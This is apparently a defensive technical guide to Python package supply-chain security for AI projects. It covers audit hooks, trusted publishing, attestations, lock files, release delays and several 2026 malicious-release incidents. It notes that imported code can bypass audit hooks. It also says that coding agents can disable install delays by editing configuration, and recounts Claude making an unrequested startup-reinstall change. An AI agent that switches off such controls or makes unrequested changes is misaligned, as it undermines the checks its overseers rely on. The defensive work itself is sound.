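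Each of these can be harmless in an AI project. PyTorch starts extra processes to load training data, and transformers downloads models while a program runs. Monitoring works better if the team knows what a job normally does. A build runner that tests the email classifier runs nearly the same steps every time, so a shell command or a connection to a new address would stand out. A developer's laptop is harder to monitor because the developer keeps trying new tools.

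New startup files are a clearer sign, because few packages have a reason to add one. A team can watch its package directories for new `.pth` and `.start` files and new copies of the `customize` modules, and check which program created them. Elastic, which makes monitoring software, publishes a ready-made rule for detecting new `.pth` files.

These alerts usually come too late to prevent theft, since malware like that in durabletask starts collecting credentials within seconds. But the team can use an early alert to identify which machine to isolate and which keys to replace, possibly before the attacker has used them.

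### Audit hooks

Python can report some of this activity itself. Its audit hooks, proposed in PEP 578 and added in Python 3.8, are functions that Python calls just before certain sensitive operations, such as importing a module, opening a file, connecting to a network address or starting a process. This harmless hook reports new processes:

```python
import subprocess
import sys

def report(event, args):
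    if event == "subprocess.Popen":
        print("new process:", args[1])

sys.addaudithook(report)
subprocess.run(["echo", "hello"])
```

On Linux or macOS, running this in a terminal prints:

```
new process: ['echo', 'hello']
hello
```

The hook runs before the new process starts. If it raises an error, Python abandons the operation, so a hook can block an action as well as record it. It can also inspect the chain of function calls that led to the event. This may show which package made the request, which is useful when a process has loaded hundreds of modules.

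An imported package can disable or bypass a Python audit hook, even though Python provides no way to remove one. The package runs in the same process as the hook, with the same permissions and memory. It can change Python objects that the hook depends on, and compiled code in an extension module can alter the interpreter's memory or make system calls without going through the functions that notify the hook. The Python documentation warns that audit hooks are not suitable for building a sandbox.

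Organisations can make tampering harder by adding the hook in C before the interpreter starts, so that it is also in place before any startup hook runs. They would have to build their own Python launcher to do this, and an extension module would still share the hook's memory. The hook also covers only its own process. It would have reported that durabletask was starting another Python program, but not what that program did, unless the new process had a hook too.

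A monitor outside the process avoids most of these problems. The open-source tool Falco, for example, collects information from the Linux kernel, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network. Ordinary code in a Python process can't alter this information. Code that has gained administrator rights might turn the monitor off, so the monitor should send its records to another machine as it makes them. These records normally show only that a Python process contacted an address, not which imported package was responsible, so an audit hook can still add useful detail.

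## What signatures and build records prove

Scanners and monitors look at what a package's code does. Signatures and build records are evidence of where the package came from, which people often mistake for evidence that it is safe. A user who trusts a release is really relying on four separate claims:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Nobody altered the file on its way to the user | an encrypted connection to PyPI and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file |
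| The named project published it | PyPI's checks on who may upload, plus a signed publishing record if the release has one |
| A named workflow built it from a named version of the source | a signed build record, called provenance |
| The code is harmless | no signature or record; someone has to examine the code |

### How trusted publishing works

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and the registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby packages have since adopted it, according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026). A project's owner first tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the project. After that setup, as PyPI (2025) explains, nobody has to handle upload tokens by hand. On GitHub, a release goes through these steps:

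1. The publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub agrees only if the workflow file gives the job permission to request one.
2. GitHub issues a signed token that names the repository, its owner, the workflow file and the branch or tag.
3. The job sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's details with the publisher that the owner registered.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload credential that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes.
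5. The job uploads the package with this credential.

If someone copies the repository to another account and runs the same workflow there, GitHub puts the other account's name in the token, so PyPI rejects the token. But PyPI can't check which program inside the approved workflow requested the credential, or whether the uploaded files match the source code.

### Attestations and the public log

An attestation is a signed statement about one file. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) defines the format that PyPI uses. PyPI had stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023, after an investigation found that nobody could meaningfully verify most of them.

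The new attestations don't require maintainers to manage a signing key. The publishing job creates a temporary key and uses its identity token to get a certificate from Sigstore, a free signing service. The certificate identifies the workflow and is valid for only a few minutes. The job signs the file's name and SHA-256 hash, then discards the key. PyPI rejects the upload unless the name and hash match the uploaded file, the signature is valid, and the certificate identifies the project's trusted publisher.

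Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that can be added to but not changed. The time of the entry shows that the job signed the file while its certificate was still valid. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root, which makes tampering visible. A user can confirm that an entry is in the log by recalculating the root, which requires only three other hashes for a log of eight entries and about 30 for a log of a billion.

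Projects can publish two kinds of attestation on PyPI. The simpler kind, a publish attestation, confirms that the file came through a trusted publisher and identifies which one, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. It doesn't describe the build, so a workflow could download a finished package from elsewhere, upload it and still get a valid attestation. The other kind, SLSA provenance, describes how a build service produced the file.

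SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far users can rely on a build record:

- **Level 1** requires a record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service that creates and signs the record.
- **Level 3** also requires the service to isolate builds. One build must not be able to put false entries in another's cache, change the environment of a later build, or reach the key that signs the records.

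According to SLSA (2026), a user at Level 2 still has to trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3, the user trusts the build service instead. GitHub projects can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so their users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

### Adoption and what installers check

PyPI reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. Of the files uploaded that year, just over 20 percent came through trusted publishing and 17 percent had an attestation. The two shares are close because PyPI's official publishing tool for GitHub has created attestations by default since version 1.11.0, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. That 17 percent is about 660,000 files, whereas in late 2024 Sigstore counted only about 20,000 attestations in total.

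At the end of 2025, neither pip nor the newer installer uv checked attestations by default. Woodruff and colleagues made no recommendation on whether installers should. An installer that refused every file without an attestation would have rejected 83 percent of the files uploaded in 2025, so a strict default would be impractical for now.

Most users therefore depend on PyPI's own check at upload. Woodruff and colleagues point out that attestations don't reduce how much users have to trust PyPI. Someone who controlled PyPI could alter a package and leave out its attestation, and pip would install it as usual.

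### What trusted publishing prevents

After the March attack on LiteLLM, Mozilla.ai gave developers five recommendations in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. It called most of them partial fixes, but wrote that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". No maintainer of its any-llm library holds a PyPI token, and the only way to publish is through the project's workflow. Mozilla.ai concluded that an attacker who took over a developer's account couldn't publish a malicious package.

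The argument is right about stored tokens, because the token theft in May's durabletask attack couldn't have happened without one. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found that three workflows in Microsoft's repository shared one publishing token. One of them ran whenever someone pushed code to any branch except the main one, and its requirement to pass tests first was switched off. Wiz's *durabletask* traced the theft to a compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to target the repository for about eight minutes on the day of the attack.

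Like Ultralytics, mistralai used trusted publishing but still allowed direct uploads. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the upload bypassed the project's trusted publishing pipeline and that the repository had no matching tag, commit or workflow run. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) found that an infected developer device was involved. These findings make a direct upload with another credential much more likely than the poisoned build cache that Nesbitt described.

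Mozilla.ai's claim about developer accounts also assumes that those accounts can't change the workflow or the code it builds. On many projects, a maintainer's GitHub account can change both. PyPI recommends requiring a person to approve each publishing job, which GitHub supports through a feature called environments. If the project registers the environment with PyPI, a job outside it can't get an upload credential.

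Approval works only while approvers control their own accounts and machines. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a maintainer of the JavaScript system Node.js, describes a stranger who pressed the author to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted maintainers of several other widely used JavaScript packages. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer may be able to approve a release as that maintainer. In October, LiteLLM's attacker approved a release with an engineer's stolen token.

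### The validly signed releases of May 2026

The clearest test of provenance came on 11 May 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. TanStack used trusted publishing, and the attacker didn't steal an npm token. TanStack's own account, reposted in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes what happened:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's repository. A workflow that measured the size of packages automatically built the proposed code, with access to the main repository's build cache.
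2. That code put altered files in the cache, under the name that the release workflow would look for. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated changes. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the altered files.
4. The attacker's code ran inside the release workflow, took its identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm.

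The size-measuring workflow had read-only permissions to make it safe. But GitHub's permission setting doesn't control writes to the cache, so the precaution had no effect on this attack.

The malicious packages had valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, the release workflow on the main branch and a machine hosted by GitHub. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as its owners intended.

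Kurmi described the attestations as SLSA Level 3, which would mean that the attack had defeated the standard's strictest build requirements. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's provenance at Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the facts support its position. A build service that met Level 3 would have prevented builds from poisoning each other's caches, which this attack depended on.

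Moving the publishing step into a separate job would have kept the identity token away from the attacker's code. But if the build job had still restored the poisoned cache, the attacker could have altered the package, as happened at Ultralytics in 2024, and the publishing job would have signed the altered package.

The malicious code also spread to packages from other publishers. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions, two of them on PyPI. Kurmi found that the malware could use the identity of the workflow it was running in to create provenance for other packages it infected, so versions beyond TanStack's 84 may also have had valid provenance. SafeDep found that the attacker published the two PyPI releases without running the projects' release workflows, so those releases did not get provenance this way.

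| Malicious releases in May | How the attacker published them | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 84 TanStack versions, npm | identity token taken from the release workflow | valid |
| mistralai 2.4.6, PyPI | outside the release workflow, after a developer device was infected | none from the release workflow |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1, PyPI | secrets exposed through an employee's stolen GitHub token | none from the release workflow |
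| three durabletask versions, PyPI | stored PyPI token | none, and none on the legitimate releases |

The guardrails-ai entry is based on Gurucul, which cites the project's own advisory. The problem for the AI packages on PyPI in May was therefore stolen credentials rather than misleading provenance. The TanStack case is relevant to Python projects because PyPI's trusted publishing relies on the same GitHub identity tokens.

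On 19 May, another wave of the campaign hit the @antv family of npm packages. Hartman reports that 42 of them displayed forged Sigstore badges on npm's website. Software that checks the signature itself should reject a forgery, but the package would look verified to a person viewing the page.

### How defenders of provenance would use it

Defenders of provenance, including the SLSA project, treat it as evidence that users can check against their own rules, and don't claim that it makes a package safe. For example, an installer could require that PyTorch's packages come from PyTorch's repository. The fake torchtriton package of 2022 would have failed that test because its author couldn't have produced provenance from a repository that PyTorch controlled.

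The records also help investigate an attack. According to PyPI (2024), the transparency log and attestations considerably narrowed the search for the cause of the first malicious Ultralytics releases.

A more ambitious rule would block a release whose origin has changed until someone has checked why. For example, if every earlier version of a package came from one workflow, an installer could stop when a new version has no attestation or comes from a different repository. The lock file format `pylock.toml` can record which identity attested each package, and brettcannon (2026) argued that this would have helped against the March attack on LiteLLM.

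A rule that compares a new release's provenance with that of earlier releases could have helped with LiteLLM only if the project had already been publishing attestations. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the compromise, so its earlier releases had no trusted publisher identity to compare against. The rule wouldn't have flagged durabletask, because none of its releases had provenance. It could have stopped the malicious mistralai release if the earlier ones had attestations. It would have accepted the TanStack packages, because their origin had not changed.

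Such a rule would also block some legitimate releases, because projects move to new repositories, rename their workflows and occasionally publish by hand when a build service is down. A company with a few hundred dependencies could ask the maintainers about each blocked release, but an installer that applied the rule for all its users would need a simple way for projects to announce a move.

Comparing provenance with other records can reveal more than provenance alone. Both TanStack release runs failed because the malware broke the tests, yet packages appeared on npm during them. SLSA argues that an alert for this mismatch would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack instead learned of the attack from an outside researcher, about half an hour after the first malicious upload. Its maintainers admit they were lucky, because malware that left the tests working could have gone unnoticed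 for hours longer.

TanStack's maintainers also complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. npm has since offered staged publishing, in which a workflow uploads a package but a person must approve it with a second factor before others can install it. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes a JavaScript project that releases this way. Staging would have given a TanStack maintainer a chance to notice the 84 unplanned versions, provided the workflow's identity could not publish packages without staging them.

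A stronger check on the build is to have an independent party rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. A poisoned cache at the original project wouldn't affect the second build, so the two packages should differ. This works best when a build produces identical files every time, which is harder to achieve for the large compiled libraries common in AI. Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source.

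Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard defines separate records for source code, covering who made each change, whether anyone reviewed it and whether the repository's protection rules were active. An installer could require these records along with the build's provenance. They would make it harder to publish unreviewed code, but a reviewer can still approve malicious code without recognising it.

### Signed models

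Model publishers can sign their files in much the same way. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's directory, lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list with the publisher's key or a Sigstore identity. A user recalculates the hashes and checks that the signature comes from the publisher they expected.

If the publisher signs the whole model directory, not just the weights, verification fails when someone later alters a configuration file or adds a Python file. Pinning a repository to a commit also fixes its contents but doesn't prove who created them. A signature can prove who did, even when the user gets the model from a company's internal copy instead of the original hub.

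The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter repository could have signed its files under another name, and the signature would have been valid. Requiring a signature from OpenAI would have exposed the imitation.

Signing also does not remove malicious pickle instructions or backdoors in a model's weights. The publisher may not know about a backdoor that came from a model or dataset they reused.

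Converting a signed pickle model to safetensors changes the files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches them. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new version, and users then have to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

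## Fixing versions and delaying updates

Users can limit which releases their installer may choose by fixing the versions, so that it adds nothing new until someone asks for it, or by refusing any release that is less than a few days old. An older version fixed in a lock file would have protected people who installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the day it appeared, which the release's valid signature didn't do.

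### How an installer chooses a version

A project usually states its requirements loosely, for example `flask>=2.0.0`. Flask, a library for building websites, could put the email classifier on a web page. Astral's *Resolution* describes how the installer uv turns such requirements into exact versions. The installer reads the project's requirements, then those of each package it has chosen, until it has a set of compatible versions. If several versions would work, uv takes the newest by default, so `flask>=2.0.0` installs Flask 3.0.0 if that is the latest. Pip normally does the same.

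This rule applies regardless of a release's age. If an attacker uploaded a malicious Flask 3.0.1, the next installation on an empty machine would fetch it. Installers may reuse PyPI's list of versions for ten minutes, according to Astral's *Package indexes*, but nothing else delays the new release.

Both installers normally keep an installed version that still meets the requirement, so a developer's laptop may go weeks without fetching a new release. A build runner that starts empty, however, fetches one on every run. This helps explain why GitHub's runners made up nearly all the machines in the sample of stolen Ultralytics data.

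### Pinning, locking and checking hashes

Pinning a direct dependency means naming one exact version:

```
flask==3.0.0
```

Pinning Flask to an earlier version keeps out a malicious Flask 3.0.1, but the installer still takes the newest acceptable version of each package Flask needs. A team that had pinned CrewAI in March could likewise have received the malicious LiteLLM as a transitive dependency.

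Locking the whole tree fixes those packages too. Astral gives the result for Flask:

```
blinker==1.7.0
click==8.1.7
flask==3.0.0
itsdangerous==2.1.2
jinja2==3.1.2
markupsafe==2.1.3
werkzeug==3.0.1
```

The command `pip freeze` prints a similar list of whatever is installed, but PyPI warns that this isn't a proper lock file because it has no hashes. A version number identifies a release, which can contain several files, and pip assumes that the same name and version mean the same package on every index. A hash identifies a single file:

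```
flask==3.0.0 --hash=sha256:<hash of the approved file>
```

If the downloaded file has a different hash, pip stops before installing it. A package with separate wheels for Linux and Windows needs a hash for each.

The pip documentation describes hash checking as "all-or-nothing". Once one requirement has a hash, pip requires a hash and an exact version for every package it installs, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker could otherwise target the one package without a hash. The option `--require-hashes` turns on hash checking even if the file contains no hashes, so a forgotten hash causes an error. Pip 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes` for projects that mix hashed packages with local code. With this option, pip still checks the hashes in the file but also installs packages without one.

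PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, and pip uses it to detect damaged downloads. That hash doesn't satisfy `--require-hashes`, because someone who could replace the file on the server could also replace its hash.

*Use “pip install” safely* recommends adding two more options:

```sh
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

With `--no-deps`, pip installs only the packages in the file. With `--only-binary :all:`, it refuses source distributions, which also avoids running build tools whose versions may not be locked. Astral notes that uv always uses the latest versions of build tools, even when the user has asked for the oldest versions of everything else. A project with locked dependencies could therefore still run a newly released malicious build tool when it builds a package from source.

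Python's packaging tools long had separate lock formats. PEP 751 defined a common one, `pylock.toml`, in which the entry for Flask looks roughly like this:

```toml
[[packages]]
name = "flask"
version = "3.0.0"
wheels = [
    { name = "flask-3.0.0-py3-none-any.whl", url = "<download address>", hashes = { sha256 = "<hash>" } },
]
```

Pip 26.1 can install from such a file with `pip install -r pylock.toml` (InfoQ, 2026), though the feature is experimental. Previously, only uv could do so. Willison's test file, which locked two modest projects, was 519 lines long. Few reviewers will read that much, but they can read the lines that change in each update.

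### The limit of a lock file

A lock file preserves the package versions selected when someone created or updated it, including any malicious release. If a developer upgraded a project's dependencies on 24 March while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was online, the lock file could have recorded that version and its correct hash. Every colleague and build runner that used the file would then have installed the malware, and the hash check would have passed.

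Once PyPI removes a malicious release, new downloads fail, but copies may remain in local caches or on a company's own package server. PyPI's settings allow uv to keep downloaded wheels indefinitely. After the torchtriton attack, PyTorch told users to uninstall the packages and clear pip's cache. A team cleaning up has to search its lock files, caches and package servers for the bad version.

### Index order and private mirrors

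Pip installed the fake torchtriton because it chooses among the files from all indexes together. By default, uv searches the indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package. PyPI comes last unless the user changes this, so if a package is on PyTorch's index, uv ignores any higher version on PyPI. Astral cites the torchtriton attack as an example of what this rule prevents. Python's *PEP 766* describes the same approach, in which a new version on a low-priority index shouldn't displace one from a "curated, approved" index. Setting uv's `unsafe-best-match` option to get pip's behaviour removes this protection.

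Search order protects only names that exist on the preferred index. If a developer misspells an internal package's name, uv won't find it on the company's index and will search PyPI, where an attacker may have registered the misspelled name. An organisation can prevent this by making its own index the only one uv searches.

Such an index is often a private mirror, a server that holds copies of public packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* suggests devpi or Artifactory, set up to offer only approved versions. Someone then has to approve each new version, which takes time. A mirror that copies any package on request avoids this work, but it would pass on a malicious release as quickly as PyPI does.

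### Release delays

Projects have to upgrade eventually, and a release delay makes upgrades safer by hiding versions younger than a set age from the installer. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives an example with made-up LiteLLM releases, in which a project accepts any version from 1.80 up to, but not including, 2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, while 1.80.8 appeared yesterday and is malicious. An ordinary upgrade installs 1.80.8, but with a one-week delay the same command installs 1.80.6.

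In less than a year, delays went from a rare feature to one that all the main Python installers support, as Nesbitt found in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026):

| Tool | Setting for a seven-day delay | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| uv | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P7D` | 26.1, April 2026 |
| Poetry | `solver.min-release-age` | 2.4.0 |
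| Mamba | `--exclude-newer` | 2.9.0, August 2026 |

Pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, which makes an installation repeatable but which someone must move forward by hand. The tool pipx, which installs command-line programs, has a `--cooldown` option that it passes on to pip or uv, according to pipx's *Dependency cooldown*. Conda, a package manager that many data scientists use, lacks the feature but has an open request for it.

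Users of pip and uv have to turn on the delay themselves. PyPI recommends doing so in the machine-wide configuration, so that it covers every installation, including those outside any project. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes dependency updates, now waits three days by default, but its delay doesn't apply when a developer runs an installer by hand.

### Which attacks a delay avoids

An installer with a delay D accepts a release only once it is D old. If PyPI stops serving a malicious release at age T, an installer whose delay is longer than T can't fetch it from there. With a shorter delay, the installer can still fetch it for a period of T − D.

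The table applies this to five attacks. Two hours is the default delay for automatic extension updates in the code editor VS Code, three days is Dependabot's default, and seven days is a common recommendation.

| Release | Time online (T) | Exposure left by 2 hours | By 3 days | By 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | about 5 days | almost 5 days | about 2 days | none |
| litellm 1.82.7, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 32 min | none | none |
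| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 42 min | none | none |
| litellm 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 h 43 min | none | none | none |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | at most 55 min | none | none | none |

Microsoft's agent-framework package is a library for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that someone uploaded two versions with a credential-stealing startup hook, at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC on 17 November, and that both were gone by 21:30.

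The table includes only attacks that were caught, so it makes delays look better than they are. William Woodruff, who made the best-known case for delays in 2025, examined ten attacks on various package registries and found that eight lasted less than a week. A seven-day delay might not have stopped the other two. An attacker who expects delays can also write malware that does nothing suspicious for its first two weeks. Woodruff called delays "incredibly effective", but insanitybit (2025) agreed only that they are easy and doubted that they are a real solution to malicious dependencies. The 2026 attacks support Woodruff's view so far, because most were over within hours.

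### Delays and security fixes

Delaying updates also delays fixes for vulnerabilities. Real Python describes a flaw called PHP2Shell, which attackers were probing before the fix came out and exploiting within hours of its release. A server updated a week after such a release would be exposed to attacks for nearly all of that week.

Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, ignore the delay for security updates by default. Someone using pip 26.1 or later can lift it for one command. The following would install transformers 5.3.0, which fixed the configuration-file flaw, even if that version had come out the same day:

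```sh
python -m pip install --no-deps --uploaded-prior-to=P0D \
    transformers==5.3.0
```

`P0D` means a delay of zero days. It applies to everything pip fetches in that command, so the command includes `--no-deps` to keep out brand-new versions of other packages. In uv, an exception can name a single package and a date. Semgrep used this for a package it had already installed, so uv would accept releases up to that date but not a malicious one published later.

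An automatic exception works only if somebody has published a warning about the vulnerability. If a project fixes a flaw without announcing it, the usual delay applies to the fix. The team also has to check regularly for known vulnerabilities, or it won't know when to make an exception by hand.

For most packages, a week's delay is short compared with the time fixes already take to reach users. Many users were still downloading vulnerable versions of transformers almost three months after the fix. An attacker also has to reach a vulnerable function before exploiting it, while a malicious release can start stealing keys as soon as Python starts. Delaying updates by default, with same-day exceptions, is therefore better than installing every update immediately. The exceptions matter most for servers that strangers can reach, such as a LiteLLM gateway.

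### If everyone waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that delaying updates works only because other people install new releases first, get hacked and raise the alarm. On this view, if everyone waited a week, they would discover attacks a week later.

Supporters reply that security companies scan releases as they appear, without waiting for victims. For example, Heffner reports that the security company Socket flagged a malicious release of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, within roughly six minutes, though the release stayed online for about three hours. Most of the exposure came after the discovery, and a universal delay would have protected users during that time without slowing Socket down.

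The record for the Python attacks described earlier is less reassuring. Security companies or analysts noticed five of the eight attacks whose discoverer is clear, and users noticed the other three, which were Ultralytics, Xinference and the March LiteLLM release. FutureSearch (2026), whose machine the LiteLLM malware had infected, was the first to report it to PyPI. If all users had delayed updating, those three attacks might have stayed online longer. A scanner that installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in a sandbox and then started Python would probably have hit the same runaway processes, but not necessarily in time.

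Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes releasing each new version to a small share of users first and then gradually to more. Fewer people would be harmed before someone noticed a malicious release, and the same users wouldn't always have to go first. But the early users could still have their keys stolen, and registries or installers would have to choose those users.

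Universal waiting is unlikely any time soon, since nearly half of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version. People who wait also choose different periods. Snyk's update service waits 21 days, for example, so an attack that went undetected through a three-day delay could still be discovered before it reached users with longer delays. Paterson's objection would be stronger if the same long delay became the default everywhere. PyPI would then need to ensure that someone examined new releases during the wait.

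### Locks and delays in AI projects

Builds for particular graphics processors complicate a delay, because the installer needs to know when each file was uploaded. PyPI provides upload times, but gsprochette found that PyTorch's separate indexes don't. With a one-week delay in force for all indexes, uv treated every wheel there as too new and refused to install torch from them. The fix was to apply the delay only to PyPI. A project can do this and also restrict what comes from the other index:

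```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"

[tool.uv.sources]
torch = { index = "pytorch" }

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "pytorch"
url = "<address of the PyTorch index>"
explicit = true
exclude-newer = false
```

With `explicit = true`, uv takes a package from the PyTorch index only if the project assigns it there, as this file does for torch. All other packages come from PyPI, where the delay applies. The delay doesn't apply to torch, so the team should lock its version and hash. Semgrep similarly exempted the company's internal index, but advises caution if such an index also mirrors public packages, because the delay wouldn't apply to those either.

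Delaying updates doesn't suit nightly builds, even where upload times are available, because people install them to get the latest changes. A team that needs a nightly build can pin one by hash and change it only deliberately. Its companion packages, such as pytorch-triton, also have to come from PyTorch's index. Most users can avoid the problem by using stable releases, which the torchtriton attack didn't affect.

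In a notebook, an installation command is often just another cell, such as `%pip install transformers`. Hosted services usually provide a fresh machine for each session, so the cell fetches the newest release every time, and a shared notebook does so for everyone who runs it. The machine-wide setting on the author's laptop doesn't travel with the notebook. The author can put the delay in the cell instead, provided the service has pip 26.1 or later:

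```
%pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P7D transformers
```

For a notebook that others will reuse, a lock file with hashes is safer than delaying updates, because a delay still lets the versions change from week to week.

Coding agents add dependencies faster than people do and may not check them. Real Python recommends making an agent ask before it installs anything. Semgrep added instructions about delays to the file that its coding agents read, and found that the agents' knowledge of the feature was often out of date. A delay set in the machine's configuration is more reliable than an instruction because it applies to the agent's ordinary install commands. But an agent that can edit the configuration or pass `P0D` can switch the delay off, so a mirror of approved packages, with direct access to PyPI blocked, is a stronger control. The mirror also helps against package names that an agent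 invents, since a seven-day delay won't stop the installation if an attacker registered the name months ago.

Reviewers should check whether a change affects when packages are installed, as well as which ones. While moving a Semgrep service from Poetry to uv, Claude changed it to reinstall its dependencies whenever it started. The automated tests passed, and the engineer found out only when the service crashed because it couldn't write to its disk. On a server with a writable disk, the change could have gone unnoticed, and without a lock file, each restart could have fetched a malicious release.

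## What imported code can reach, and how isolation limits it

Locks and release delays make a malicious release less likely to reach a machine. If one gets through, the damage depends on what the importing process is allowed to do. Operating systems grant permissions to whole processes, usually according to the user account that started them, so imported code has all the permissions of the process that imports it. In the email script, a package meant only to format dates could read every file the developer can read.

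| Where the import happens | What the code can usually reach |
|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | source code, SSH keys, browser data, cloud logins and the tokens of coding tools |
| Build runner | the source, the job's environment variables, the files it is building and any identity or publishing rights the job has |
| Notebook server | datasets, other notebooks under the same account, keys that users typed into cells and the server's cloud identity |
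| Training cluster | training data and model weights on shared storage, and sometimes credentials for other machines |
| Inference gateway | the model providers' keys, and users' prompts and answers |

The code can often change these things as well as copy them. On a training cluster, it could alter the weights of a model that another team is about to release.

Some of this access doesn't need a key stored on the machine's disk. A machine rented from a cloud provider often has its own identity, and any process on it can request a token for that identity from a local address. The process can then use the token to fetch whatever the identity is allowed to read, which can include many secrets. For example, the malware in Microsoft's durabletask package had separate collectors for Amazon's secret stores, according to SafeDep.

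### The agent-framework releases of November 2026

The malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, searched for stored keys and new tokens. On 25 November, Taylor (2026) confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that someone had uploaded them without authorisation, but didn't explain how. Read thinks the attacker may have uploaded 1.26.1 directly to PyPI. The project's repository had no tag for that version, and it came only as a wheel, whereas genuine releases also include a source distribution.

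PyPI quarantined 1.26.1 at 21:06 UTC, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded 1.26.2 about two minutes later. The security company StepSecurity reported that someone had added a new maintainer account to the project shortly before the uploads, but Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, found no other source confirming this.

Both versions still installed the genuine core of the framework, so programs worked as usual. Meanwhile, a startup hook collected the following, as Read describes:

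- **Environment variables** whose names contained words such as TOKEN, AZURE, GITHUB or OPENAI. The malware looked in its own process and in up to 300 others on the same machine.
- **Credential files**, up to 60 in the first version and 80 in the second. They included the settings of Azure's command-line tool, Git, Docker and pip, and Hugging Face tokens.
- **Azure identity tokens** for 12 services, including file storage, AI services and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets.
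- **Build identity tokens** from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service. Version 1.26.2 also requested them from GitHub Actions.

The GitHub request could return a token only in a job with the permission `id-token: write`, which trusted publishing also needs. If a company had set up Azure to trust that workflow, the attacker could exchange the token for access to the company's Azure account. In *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Markovic, 2026), Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, says that a build system able to request new access "is itself a credential". A company that replaced only its stored keys would have missed this route into its Azure account.

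Nobody has shown that the malware obtained a new token. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports JFrog's finding that the Azure DevOps request contained a mistake and would have failed. But the malware could still have taken the ordinary Azure DevOps access token from any job that had put it in an environment variable.

### Estimating how many machines were exposed

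Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives about 190,000 downloads a month and a window of about 45 minutes, from 20:35 to roughly 21:20 UTC. If downloads were spread evenly over a 30-day month:

- Downloads per minute: 190,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 60) ≈ 4.4
- Downloads in the window: 4.4 × 45 ≈ 200

StepSecurity's more exact quarantine times exclude the two minutes between the versions and end the window at 21:16. The window is then 39 minutes long, which corresponds to about 170 downloads.

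The number of compromised machines could be much lower than the 200 downloads. Some projects had pinned an older version. If 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, about 80 to 100 of the downloads would have been malicious. Some downloads also come from mirrors and scanners that never start Python with the package installed, and a build system may have downloaded the package several times.

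There are also reasons to expect more. The releases appeared on a Tuesday afternoon in the eastern United States, when developers and build runners are busier than average. Automatic update services began proposing the upgrade within six minutes, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Hardening Python AI Test Pipelines Against .pth Startup Hooks* (2026). Many projects test such proposals automatically. A company's mirror or a container image could also spread a single download to many machines after PyPI had removed the original.

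The stolen data gives a second, very incomplete count. The malware sent it to a free address on webhook.site, a service for inspecting web requests, which stores at most 100 requests per address. Read found that the address had captured no more than 50 requests. AI in Testing Daily reports that researchers linked 17 of these to three victims. The malware could send a request each time Python started, so one busy machine could account for many of them. Other requests may be missing, since JFrog found that the address was returning rate-limit errors. The evidence supports at least three victims and perhaps a few hundred downloads, but no reliable total.

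### Why Python can't confine a module

Python would be much safer if a program could import a package and deny it access to files, keys and the network. But modules in the same process share their objects, and any of them can change the others. This harmless example replaces a function in the standard `json` module, which turns data into text:

```python
# helper.py
import json

original = json.dumps

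def announced(data):
    print("helper saw:", data)
    return original(data)

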